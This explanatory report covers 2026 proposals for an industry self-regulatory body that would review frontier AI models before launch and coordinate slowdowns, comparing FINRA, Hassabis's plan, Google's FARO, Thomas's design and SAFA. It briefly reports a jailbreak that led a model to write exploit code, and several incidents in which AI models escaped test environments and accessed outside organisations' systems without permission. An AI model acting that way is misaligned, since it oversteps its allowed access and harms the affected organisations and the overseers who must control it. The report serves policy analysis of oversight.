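# Self-regulatory bodies for frontier AI: reviewing models before launch and coordinating slowdowns

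## What a self-regulatory body is and why AI companies proposed one in 2026

A self-regulatory organisation (SRO) is a private body that writes and enforces rules for the firms in an industry and is funded by those firms. The best-known American example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokerage firms. In 2026 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic began planning a similar body for AI, which would set standards for testing the most capable models before their release. According to *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026), Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, also wanted the body to be able to slow the whole industry down if necessary.

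Some SROs are supervised, meaning that a government agency must approve their rules and can change or overturn both rules and penalties. Congress has used this arrangement for securities, futures trading, the electricity grid and horse racing, according to Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*. Mark Thomas, a Harvard law graduate, has been arguing since April for a supervised SRO for AI. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, gives the nuclear industry's SRO as an example of an unsupervised one. The industry created it after the accident at Three Mile Island, but a federal agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, closely monitors the industry itself.

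### One rule's path through FINRA

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency for the securities markets, supervises FINRA. A brokerage firm must belong to FINRA to trade securities. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, and industry fees fund its budget of $1.3 billion, which is almost as large as the SEC's. Its board has 10 governors from the industry and 12 public governors, who cannot have any material business relationship with a member firm.

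If FINRA wants to change how firms must supervise their employees, it drafts the new rule itself. A minor or uncontroversial change takes effect as soon as FINRA publishes it, and for the next 60 days the public can comment and the SEC can reverse it. A wholesale rewrite takes effect only after the public has commented and the SEC has approved it. That often takes a few months, which is still faster than passing an act of Congress. The SEC can also "abrogate, add to, and delete from" the rules of any SRO it oversees, though Thomas notes that it rarely edits them.

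The rule now has the force of law for every member. FINRA monitors the firms' operations, sends in examiners and investigates suspected breaches. If it finds that a firm has failed to supervise its brokers, it can fine the firm, make it repay customers, suspend it or bar it permanently. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and then to a federal court. If FINRA is too lenient, the SEC can bring its own case.

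Much of this depends on compulsory membership. Brokerages fear a permanent bar because they have no other body to join. If membership were voluntary, the worst an SRO could do to a member would be to expel it, and the firm could stay in business.

The supervisor's powers also vary by industry. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission can order the SRO for the electricity grid to propose a standard on a particular subject, but Thomas points out that it cannot impose consequences if the proposal is inadequate. A supervised SRO can therefore have quite weak oversight, so readers of a plan for an AI body need to check exactly what the supervisor could do.

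### How it differs from other bodies

The AI industry already has an association, the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. It identifies best practices, supports the development of standards, promotes research, and helps companies and governments share information. Thomas calls it a "proto-SRO", but that term overstates its power, because the Forum cannot bind firms against their will. Companies can decline to join, and no statute gives the Forum authority over its members.

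A standards committee writes technical specifications, such as how to run a test and report the result. It cannot inspect or punish firms, so its specifications become compulsory only when someone else requires them. For example, the European Union's AI Act imposes the legal duties, and private committees, in which industry has most of the seats, fill in the technical detail.

A government agency can have all the legal force it needs, but Thomas argues that it usually cannot pay market salaries or change its rules quickly. He estimates that a high-quality AI engineer earns roughly $1 million a year, far above the civil service scale, and ordinary federal rulemaking requires a slow notice-and-comment process. He concedes that Congress could in theory lift both restrictions for a new AI agency, but argues that in practice it does not write such statutes. Both weaknesses therefore result from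 how Congress usually legislates, and a reader who thinks Congress could act differently for AI has less reason to prefer an SRO.

### The AI terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time, and a frontier lab is a company that develops such models. Any rule for frontier models needs a test of which models count, and the usual test is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. Thomas would initially set the threshold at 10^26 operations, which only a handful of models on the market had exceeded by July 2026. Training compute is easy to state, but it measures the scale of training rather than what the model can do, so he would have the supervising agency eventually replace it with a test of capability.

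Customers mostly use frontier models over the internet, and the developer can switch a model off. But when a developer releases an open-weight model, it publishes the trained parameters, so anyone with the hardware can run or alter the model, and nobody can recall the copies.

In pre-launch review, an outside body tests a model before the developer releases it. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department, does some of this testing. Labs also use their own models inside the company (internal deployment), often before any release, so a model may already have been in use for some time when it is reviewed. A review that covers only public launches misses this use, so Thomas also wants safety tests for models that are never released.

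A coordinated slowdown is an agreement or order under which several frontier labs delay or reduce development together. If development stops altogether, it is a pause. OpenAI has said it will press for compatible international approaches to deciding "when and how development should slow or stop". Delaying the release of one finished model is a much smaller step, because the lab can keep training its successor in the meantime.

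### The race and the closed laboratory

A lab that takes longer over safety launches later, so it loses customers to its rivals and may lose the investors whose money it needs for the next round of computing. Thomas calls this a collective action problem, because each lab might prefer that all of them take more care, yet none gains by being the only careful one. His main example is Anthropic, which dropped a safety guarantee for new models and explained that it no longer thought "it made sense for us to make unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead". He adds that OpenAI, under the same pressure, spent less time on safety tests before release.

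Anthropic's explanation may be self-serving, since a company that wanted to ship faster for any other reason would also have a strong incentive to blame the competition. But the case for a common rule does not depend on Anthropic's motives. If every lab has to run the same tests, no lab can get ahead of a more careful one by skipping them. This works only to the extent that the rule covers all the serious rivals, which is hard to achieve when some of them are in China.

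Frontier models are also hard for outsiders to inspect. To judge how dangerous a model is, an outsider would want to know about its training data, the training methods and the lab's own safety results. The labs keep much of this secret, and some of it exists only as the know-how of their staff. SiliconANGLE (2026) contrasted frontier models with aircraft and uranium enrichment plants, which inspectors can physically examine. Labs develop the models inside data centres, where outsiders can see little of the work, so it is hard to tell whether a lab is following agreed rules or racing ahead in secret. This is a problem for the labs as well as for a would-be regulator, because no lab can be sure that a rival that promised to slow down has done so.

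An SRO is supposed to help with this by bringing in people who already understand the models. Thomas would have the labs lend their safety researchers to the committees that draft the rules. He would also let small rule changes take effect at once, because a rule written for one generation of models fits the next one badly. He thinks models have to be checked before release, since a court cannot undo a catastrophe. The obvious worry is capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees instead of the public, because the people who understand the models best work for those firms.

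### Washington steps in twice

None of this was new in 2026, but it became urgent in June, when the federal government restricted two companies' models within two weeks and had no settled procedure for doing so.

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a notice to a particular company that it needs a licence. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the government had never applied export controls to AI models in this way. The letter covered access by any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality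 in real time, so it switched both versions off for everyone.

The cause was a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model past its safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), weaker models, including some from competitors, could find the same flaws and produce the same demonstration. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. The government let a set of US organisations back onto Mythos 5 on 26 June. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and access returned the next day.

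Most of what the public knows about the dispute comes from Anthropic. The government did not publish its order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted in June, and Anthropic says the letter gave no specifics about the security concern. Officials may have had better reasons than the company's account suggests. Even so, the process differed sharply from FINRA's, because Anthropic had no published rule to consult beforehand and the public had no draft to comment on.

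Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations had joined the company's own teams in attacking Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours before launch. The trouble was that nobody had settled how bad a jailbreak must be before a model is taken off the market. Anthropic has since begun drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how little effort those attacks need and how easily others could find it. Anthropic did not dispute that government should be able to block an unsafe release, but it wanted a statutory process for doing so.

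Two White House offices then asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, before its release, to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model ahead of its launch. OpenAI complied and called its participation voluntary, but said that such a process should not become "the long-term default", as Cybersecurity Dive reported. CAISI ran further tests while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the company had clearance to release the model, and OpenAI announced a public launch for 9 July.

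The White House disputed the phrase. "No such permission is required or granted," an official said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), pointing to an executive order of 2 June that rules out any mandatory licence for releasing a model. The order instead called for a voluntary scheme in which companies give the government early access for up to 30 days, according to Fortune (2026). Within one month, one lab had lost its product to a compulsory order and another had held its product back at the request of officials, who said it could refuse.

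Both companies complained that the measures were excessive. By July the administration was considering a FINRA-like regulator for AI, partly to give the labs more certainty, as Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported. The idea predated the restrictions, since Thomas had published his first article in April, but the restrictions gave the labs and some officials a shared reason to want something more predictable. The labs had not yet agreed on a FINRA-like body, though. In July, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted a federal agency like the one for aviation, and Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted an international forum.

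### From the June papers to SAFA

- 2 June: OpenAI publishes its blueprint for a federal framework, as Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) records. Anthropic and Google publish frameworks the same month. Google's version of the SRO is called a FARO, for frontier AI regulatory organization.
- 14 July: Hassabis publishes his proposal.
- By 20 July: news emerges of the administration's own plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped to develop.
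- September: Amodei calls on AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. The three labs had already been discussing a standards body, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*.
- 15 September: OpenAI confirms the joint work, in The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).
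- 24 September: The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reveals the plan for a Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), without government oversight. A draft White House order for a supervised body had stalled.
- 29 September: six companies sign the White House accord, a voluntary commitment that Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, places on the path to self-regulation.
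- End of 2026 or early 2027: the three labs' hoped-for launch date for SAFA, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*.

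## The case for an industry body supervised by government

Supporters of a supervised SRO argue that it would combine the labs' expertise with the government's authority. The labs employ most of the people who can test a frontier model, and the government struggles to hire those people or keep pace with their work. But the government can make rules for the whole industry, while no lab can make rules for its rivals. In the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026), Joseph Hoefer of the public affairs firm Monument Advocacy describes the arrangement as "delegate expertise, not sovereignty". A private body would test models and recommend action, and a federal agency would decide what companies are required to do.

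Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, argued in a podcast interview that an industry body could offer market pay and act quickly (*Google's Kent Walker on Regulating Frontier AI*, Frazier and Walker, 2026). A body funded by industry fees can pay computer scientists what the labs pay them. At Thomas's estimate of $1 million a year for a good engineer, 200 engineers would cost $200 million, less than a sixth of FINRA's budget. Speed matters because new models arrive every few months, while a standard that Congress writes into law can go unchanged for years. Walker compares the body to Underwriters Laboratories, the private company that tests electrical goods, and wants it to update its tests as models change.

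Money may not solve the staffing problem. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy write that the scarcest resource is people who can test frontier models in a scientifically valid way. A new body would compete with the labs for these few specialists.

Industry funding also has political advantages. Congress could not underfund the body through annual appropriations, and Fortune (2026) predicted that the White House would like a plan in which the labs pay instead of taxpayers.

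The case for binding rules is that they remove the disadvantage a careful lab faces in the race described earlier, because its competitors must follow the same rules. Thomas also argues that the threat of lawsuits gives labs too little reason to take care, because a lab that caused a catastrophe would owe far more than it could pay. Private insurers cannot cover losses that large either. The whole pool of private nuclear insurers, for example, offers policies of only $500 million, less than the cover on a single commercial aircraft.

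The supervisor's veto is meant to keep this private power answerable to the public. Thomas also argues that a private non-profit would be more independent than a new public regulator, because the president could not dismiss its board. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, so a new public regulator would follow the party in power.

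Thomas also thinks an SRO has the best political chances of any form of AI regulation because it offers something to both the industry's allies and safety advocates. The industry's allies want a federal law that overrides state AI laws but cannot pass one without safety advocates, who want enforceable rules but cannot get them if the industry blocks every bill. Hoefer cites Colorado, which enacted a broad AI law in 2024 and rewrote it two years later, as an example of what companies want to escape.

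### Hassabis's essay, step by step

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis argues that artificial general intelligence, a system with all the cognitive abilities of a human, is probably only a few years away. He thinks the race between companies and between countries leaves too little time to prepare for it. He therefore proposes that the United States set up a "Standards Body" on the FINRA model, paid for mostly by industry, with independent technical experts and open-source representatives on its board. In Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, he added that most board members would be independent, including winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and that he wanted the body running before the end of 2026.

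Under the scheme, the body chooses and regularly updates a set of benchmarks, which are standard tests for scoring models. A model that scores above certain thresholds counts as frontier-class, and its developer becomes a "Frontier Lab", a title that Hassabis expects companies to want for its prestige. The rules could cover frontier-class models from any country, open or closed, and would exempt models below the thresholds. A developer knows its compute budget before training but learns the scores only afterwards, so it may find out late that the rules apply.

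Frontier Labs would first adopt some practices that the body encourages but does not require, such as publishing technical details of their models, vetting key staff and funding safety research. They would also voluntarily share each new model with the body "up to 30 days before release". Read literally, this is a maximum, so a lab that handed over its model three days before launch would still comply. The same limit appears in the executive order of 2 June. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) traced it to the venture capitalist David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, who had argued for a shorter window than others wanted.

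During the review, the body would work with federal agencies and the national laboratories to test whether the model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and whether it tried to deceive people or get around its own safeguards when acting as an agent. The body would revise the tests perhaps every quarter, replacing those that had become too easy. At first it would write them in consultation with the AI companies whose models it reviews. Later it would build its own held-out tests, which the companies could not train a model to pass because they would not have seen them.

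Under Hassabis's plan, once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the US market. This is the largest step in the plan, because testing that had been voluntary would become a condition of access to the market. Hassabis does not say who would decide that the tests were ready, or whether Congress would have to act first.

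The labs would also work with the body on critical flaws found after release, such as the jailbreak of Fable 5. But Hassabis proposes no scale for rating a flaw's severity and no power to withdraw a model, the two things in dispute in June.

He covers the slowdown in part of one sentence, where he writes that if the situation were serious enough, the framework could extend to "coordinating a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs if deemed necessary". He does not say who would decide. It could be the board, the federal supervisor or the labs by a vote. The choice matters a great deal because the leading lab has the most to lose from a slowdown and a lab that is behind may gain time to catch up, so labs would vote partly on their market position. He also gives no test for when a slowdown is necessary, such as a benchmark score, an accident or the judgement of the experts. He sets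 no length for the slowdown and no condition for ending it, and he mentions no way for a lab to appeal.

A deeper difficulty is that the rest of the plan concerns the release of models, whereas a slowdown in development would limit their training. The required pass would control what a lab may sell in the United States. To coordinate a slowdown, the body would need to know about training runs inside the labs, and Hassabis proposes no inspections that would provide this information.

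Some vagueness is fair in a short essay, and it may have helped him win support, since company leaders could back the recommendations without agreeing on when their own companies would stop. Claims Journal reported that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Satya Nadella of Microsoft all praised the recommendations.

### Google's slower start

A month before the essay, Hassabis's employer, Google, had published a more cautious plan. *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposes the FARO and links to Thomas's April article as a source for the idea. It lists many precedents, including FINRA, the electricity grid's SRO, the state bar associations and the American Medical Association. These bodies vary in strength, since brokerages must join FINRA to trade but doctors can practise without joining the American Medical Association.

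In Google's view, nobody has yet agreed what a safe frontier model looks like. Until there are agreed standards, each lab would publish its own safety framework, covering levels of risk, the precautions for each level, the security of unreleased models and an emergency plan. Once a year, an outside auditor would check whether the lab had followed its framework. Because this audit is procedural, a lab with lax rules could pass.

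The lab would choose and pay its auditor, who would work from a fixed set of documents. The lab could respond to the findings and plan corrections before the auditor finished the report, which would then go confidentially to the FARO. Before releasing a "materially new" frontier model, the lab would also attest to the FARO that it had followed its framework and done suitable testing. Google's reasons for secrecy are reasonable, since a report on a model's weaknesses could help an attacker, but outsiders would be unable to tell whether an audit had found problems.

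Google therefore asks for less than Hassabis on almost every binding part of his plan. The FARO would not test models itself in the early years. Google proposes no 30-day review by the body, no pass mark and, in its chapter on frontier models, no power to slow development. Later, labs "could be required" to submit models to substantive audits by independent auditors. Hassabis wants an independent majority on the board, but Google proposes only a combination of independent directors and industry representatives.

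Google's plan is stricter in one respect, because it would require labs to publish and follow a safety framework, whereas Hassabis would only encourage such practices. Google also wants labs to give the government early access to models with dangerous new abilities, as the June order envisages. Walker describes the FARO as a complement to classified testing by government agencies, so the hardest tests would take place outside it.

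An annual audit suits an industry whose products change slowly. A lab that releases several models a year could launch and replace one between audits, and the FARO's only check on that model would be the lab's own signed attestation. The plan would still be quicker to set up than a testing body, and it would create a record of what each lab had promised. If a model later caused harm, a false attestation would be easier to prove than a general failure of care.

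### Thomas's design

Thomas wrote his second article after both proposals had appeared, and complained that they left out the institutional details. He supplies most of them.

Membership would be compulsory for any company that maintains a model trained with at least 10^26 operations. The supervisor would control that threshold, with advice from the SRO, and could also designate individual companies that had organized their business to stay below it. Google would start from the same number but might let the FARO write the capability test that replaces it, and Hassabis would give the body control of its benchmarks. Hoefer agrees with Thomas that the supervisor should control the threshold, because members who set it can use it to burden new competitors or exempt themselves.

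Choosing the supervisor is harder, and Thomas finds something wrong with every candidate. The supervisor would approve the SRO's rules and budget, hear appeals, punish the SRO if it neglected its duties, and bring its own cases against labs.

| Candidate | Thomas's objection |
|---|---|
| SEC | Unmatched experience with SROs, but no expertise in cyber or biological threats |
| Federal Trade Commission, Federal Communications Commission | Political baggage and cultures ill-suited to AI |
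| New independent agency | The hardest to get through Congress, and years to build |
| Committee of several agencies | Cumbersome in past use |
| Department of Energy | No regulatory culture, and a tendency to treat every question as one about energy |
| Treasury | Too far from the technical work |
| Commerce Department | Leans towards industry |

In April he wanted a new agency, but by July he had settled on the Commerce Department because CAISI is already there. He would move CAISI's model-testing unit out of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes standards and does not regulate, and build the supervisor around that unit. He is less worried than he might be about Commerce's sympathy for industry, because he expects any supervisor to follow the president's politics.

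Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three. In April Thomas proposed giving every member firm a seat, but he now wants the members to elect a smaller number of industry governors, so that no company can use its seat to push rules that hurt a rival. Governors would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them. Thomas thinks it matters less than Hassabis does that governors include Turing Award winners. The staff would write the rules and run the tests, so governors would mainly need judgement and a willingness to challenge powerful companies, which he thinks an activist investor is more likely to have than an eminent academic.

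A candidate for an independent seat would need the votes of a majority of the industry governors and a majority of the sitting independents. Thomas wants governors whom the industry respects, but the rule would also let the labs block anyone they expected to be tough. That would weaken the protection the independent majority is supposed to give. The supervisor could veto a candidate, so the president would also have some influence on the board. A statute or a special selection committee would have to choose the first independent governors.

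For rulemaking, he combines the two supervisory powers described earlier. The supervisor could ask the SRO for a rule on a given subject by a legal deadline, as the energy regulator can, and could impose its own rule if the SRO's response was inadequate, as the SEC can. He argues that without this threat, the SRO's best strategy would be to write one set of rules that satisfied the statute and then stop. To keep a political supervisor from taking over the drafting, he would limit the subjects it could address, require public comment on its requests and let courts settle disputes.

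His two articles conflict on how quickly rules could change. In April he proposed letting small changes, such as an updated benchmark, take effect at once, with the agency free to suspend them later. In July he wrote that the supervisor must approve every new rule, because the Constitution limits what private bodies can do without government approval. The promised speed therefore depends on how quickly the government approves routine updates, and the July design sets no deadline. If approval takes months, it would be too slow for tests that Hassabis wants to revise every quarter.

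Examiners, separate from the staff who design the tests, would check how a lab selects data, trains models and monitors them after release. If a lab disputed a finding, the two sides would first try to agree on a remedy. If they failed, the case would go to formal adjudication, with appeals to the SRO's board, then the supervisor and finally a federal court. The SRO would mostly impose lighter penalties, such as extra tests, and leave suspensions and large fines to the supervisor.

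Each lab would also appoint safety officers. They might need a licence from the SRO to sign off tests, and a committee of them could take warnings straight to the SRO's board. An officer who refused to sign would then have professional standing outside the company, much as an actuary does.

The funding plan also changed between the articles. In April, the labs would have paid fees. In July, Thomas proposed a levy on companies that sell computing power, with legal limits on its size as a share of computing spending. These companies would pass the cost on to their customers, so the money would come from the whole industry, including people who run foreign models on American machines, and no single lab could threaten to withhold it. The funders would not be fully separate from the labs, since Google both develops frontier models and sells computing power.

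Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy want to go further. They compare labs that fund their own evaluators with the banks that paid the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. They think industry could pay for shared testing equipment, but only neutral funders should pay for defining "safe". This conflicts directly with the reason for having an SRO, which is that the industry helps write the rules. A compromise would let industry experts advise on the standards but not let the industry pay the people who decide them.

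A body with early access to every lab's models would also become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies, and some of its findings would be national secrets. Google would give FARO staff security clearances, which would allow them to handle the secrets but add little protection against a break-in.

Foreign companies would have to obey the rules without a vote or a board seat. Thomas points out that foreign nationals cannot get the clearances needed for sensitive tests, and that Congress would never let a Chinese firm help test Mythos's hacking abilities. The law would bar American cloud companies and resellers from offering a closed foreign model until the SRO had certified the version on sale.

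Open-weight models need different treatment because a foreign developer that has already published its model has no reason to pay for American tests. Thomas would put the duty on whoever deploys the model in the United States. The supervisor would test open-weight models at public expense and register those that pass. A company could deploy only a registered model, and would have to declare, under penalty, that it had not weakened the safeguards or added dangerous abilities.

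None of this stops someone from running a downloaded copy on a private machine. Thomas accepts the gap because businesses account for most of the use and much of the risk. That reasoning is persuasive for ordinary failures but less so for deliberate misuse, because one attacker with enough hardware would not need a registered supplier. Hassabis told Axios that open models beyond any government's control could have dangerous cyber, biological and nuclear capabilities within 18 months. If he is right, requiring models to pass a review before they enter the US market would not control the ones that worry him most.

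Thomas and Google hope that countries will eventually test their own companies' models and accept one another's results. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy doubt that allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo would readily accept an American body funded by American companies as the judge of international standards.

A complete version would need an act of Congress, but Thomas thinks the work could start without one. The president could use the Defense Production Act, which allows the government to sponsor agreements between companies, to set up a voluntary body protected from antitrust law. The government could then limit its AI purchases to companies that met the body's standards. Hoefer would also start with a voluntary scheme, and notes that Congress did not generally require brokers to join an SRO until 1983. He proposes that any compulsory scheme expire after five years unless Congress renews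 it, so that the body would have to show it had improved security without becoming a cartel.

### A failed test on day 12

Suppose a lab submits a new model for testing 30 days before its planned launch. On day 12, with 18 days left, the model breaks into a simulated company network. Under the test rules, a model that can do this can't be released.

In the voluntary phase of Hassabis's plan, the body would tell the lab its findings, and the lab would decide whether to train a new safeguard, postpone the launch or go ahead on day 30. He does not say whether the body would also inform the government or the public. If it did, the lab would be under strong pressure to wait, and officials could still use export controls, as they did in June. If the findings stayed private, a lab that feared falling behind its rivals might launch anyway.

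Once the tests became compulsory, the same lab could not deploy the model in the United States until the model passed. Hassabis does not say how soon the lab could try again or who would hear a complaint that the test was faulty. While it waited, the lab might use the model internally, including to help develop the next one, because it would need a pass only to deploy the model in the market.

Under Google's initial plan, the FARO would not have run the test. Either the lab or a government agency with early access would have found the problem. If the lab's own framework required stronger safeguards at this level of ability, the lab would have to add them before it could honestly attest that it had complied. If the framework had no such requirement, the lab could attest and launch on day 30. The annual auditor might examine the decision months later, and the auditor's report would remain confidential.

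Thomas describes a similar case in his April article, using a test for biological risk. A score above the threshold would trigger further tests, and the lab could not release the model until the results were good enough or it had reduced the danger. So on day 12, the planned launch date would no longer determine when the lab could release the model. The lab could not use the model internally either, because Thomas's tests also cover internal deployment. If it released the model anyway, the SRO could suspend it and impose fines, and the supervisor could sue if the SRO did nothing.

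The lab could appeal all the way to a federal court, but a long appeal would be of little use when models go out of date within months. It would probably train a filter, show that it works and ask for another test, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. The quality of that second test would matter more than the right of appeal. Hoefer thinks the SRO should only recommend serious penalties, and the supervisor should review them before they take effect. A supervisor without its own engineers would have little choice but to accept the SRO's recommendation.

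### The Bessent plan and the stalled order

According to Claims Journal, the plan that Bessent helped to develop would have the new regulator report to the SEC and give both Wall Street and Silicon Valley a larger part in setting safety standards. Banks wanted protection from AI-assisted cyberattacks, and the labs wanted consistent treatment. In July it was still unclear what tests the body would run, who would pay for it and what the SEC would do, so nobody outside the administration could have worked out how the plan would handle the failed test. If the SEC heard appeals, as it does for FINRA, it would have to judge a hacking test without the technical staff to do so.

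Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing the plan by 20 July. Officials sped up their work after the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model that rivalled more expensive American ones and triggered a fall in AI shares. In mid-August they briefed Trump, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic on a body modelled on FINRA, according to Tech Times UK's *Zuckerberg Privately Warned Trump on AI Regulation* (2026). A draft executive order was already circulating in the administration. It had stalled by 27 August, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*, and Hess (2026) reported the same a day later in *US still pinning down AI approach*.

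The most likely cause is opposition from people who could speak to Trump directly. Trump called Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, in the week of 17 August, and Zuckerberg objected to the plan. Zuckerberg did not ask Trump to drop it, but wanted any appointees to share the administration's relaxed view of regulation. In an essay that month, he also warned that a policy delaying a model by even a month would "add significant risk to American leadership" over China. A 30-day review does not have to delay a launch by a full month if the lab prepares for the launch at the same time, but a failed test could easily delay it by more.

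Sacks opposed the whole design. He mocked it as a system that would leave models "lined up in a queue", according to The News International's *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (2026). He preferred a voluntary body like the Motion Picture Association, which rates films without government enforcement. He said that Musk agreed with him, although Musk had praised Hassabis's proposal in July. Sacks mainly feared that voluntary standards would later become compulsory, according to Webull's *David Sacks Calls AI Regulation a 'Trojan Horse'*. He had made a similar argument in May, when Trump postponed an earlier order on voluntary testing (Fortune, 2026). His fear describes Hassabis's plan accurately, since the essay proposes moving from voluntary sharing to a required pass. Supporters can answer that the second step should need a vote in Congress, as Hoefer suggests.

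Axios' *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (2026) described wider tension over AI policy between the Commerce Department and the White House technology office. In early September, officials were still weighing the FINRA model against a voluntary ratings scheme. In *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run*, Constantin (2026) saw a pattern in which binding review became voluntary review after the industry had contacted officials.

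The voluntary White House accord of 29 September fits that pattern. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traced the idea to a conversation involving Zuckerberg. By then Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were already planning a body that would need no executive order because the government would not supervise it.

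## The case for a body the companies run themselves

Supporters of a purely private body can agree that a supervised SRO would be stronger and still argue that the labs should not wait for one, because Washington is unlikely to create it soon. The draft executive order has stalled, and President Trump opposes federal legislation. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute after the November elections, Londono (2026) said in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that members of the new Congress want heavy regulation of AI but that any bill has to survive a presidential veto. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, and Trump's term runs until January 2029. The labs could release many generations of models before a statute sets a common standard.

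The White House also seems to have asked the companies to go first. According to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of The Information's reporting, officials told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards within the industry before the government went any further. If so, the labs cannot get a supervised body by waiting for the government to act, because officials want the industry standards first.

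Another reason not to wait is that the labs' specialists could already learn a lot from one another. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that joint testing, shared information and pooled resources could reduce catastrophic risks, although fear of antitrust law may deter the labs. This year's accidents show what they could gain. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and accessed other organisations' systems without permission, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. OpenAI and Meta also disclosed incidents in which their models got out of test environments. The labs could adopt a common reporting rule without an act of Congress. Each lab would then hear promptly how a rival's model had escaped and could check its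 own systems for the same weakness.

Legal force could come later. OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House proposal that would require labs to embed outside evaluators in their development work (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). Such a law would need a way to decide who is competent to evaluate a frontier model, and a private body that had spent a few years certifying auditors could supply one.

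Courts might use the standards even sooner. OpenAI faces a class action over its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. Duball points out in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that a developer's liability is hard to assess without concrete rules. A judge could compare a lab's conduct with a written industry standard, possibly even if the lab had never joined the body.

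This part of the case is the least certain, because a private body could also make a law less likely. Congress might see it working and decide it doesn't need to act.

### What is known about SAFA

The companies have confirmed very little. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI acknowledged the joint work on 15 September and traced the idea to Hassabis's proposal. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, has also confirmed the work, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026).

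The body's reported name, launch date, functions and leadership candidates all come from unnamed people who spoke to The Information. Many outlets repeated the story but added little evidence, and Stan told readers that The Next Web had not verified it. As of early December 2026, the labs do not appear to have announced a launch, a chief executive or a list of members, although they had hoped to start as early as the end of the year.

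On the unnamed sources' account, SAFA would have four functions:

- supporting tests by third parties before a lab deploys a model;
- setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents;
- turning the labs' earlier voluntary promises into working standards;
- setting the qualifications for independent auditors of models and labs.

The third function could matter a lot, because two labs can both promise to test for biological risk while one means an afternoon of questions and the other means weeks of laboratory work with experts. A shared standard would define what the promise requires, and an auditor could then check whether a lab had kept it. The standards would be voluntary, according to 信報財經新聞's *AI風險丨谷歌OpenAI和Anthropic傳成立安全標準機構*.

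The working group has not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. Some members think CAISI lacks the resources for the increasingly complex tests that frontier models need, and they want to add tests beyond CAISI's. 李 reports that the group has also not decided how the two bodies would divide the work or whether their roles would overlap.

If SAFA tests models itself, it needs engineers, computing power and early access to its founders' most valuable products, and the public has to trust a body that judges the companies that founded it. If it only sets standards and certifies testers, it can start sooner and cost less. But each lab would then probably choose its own tester from an approved list, much as in Google's plan for the FARO, and testers would compete for the labs' business.

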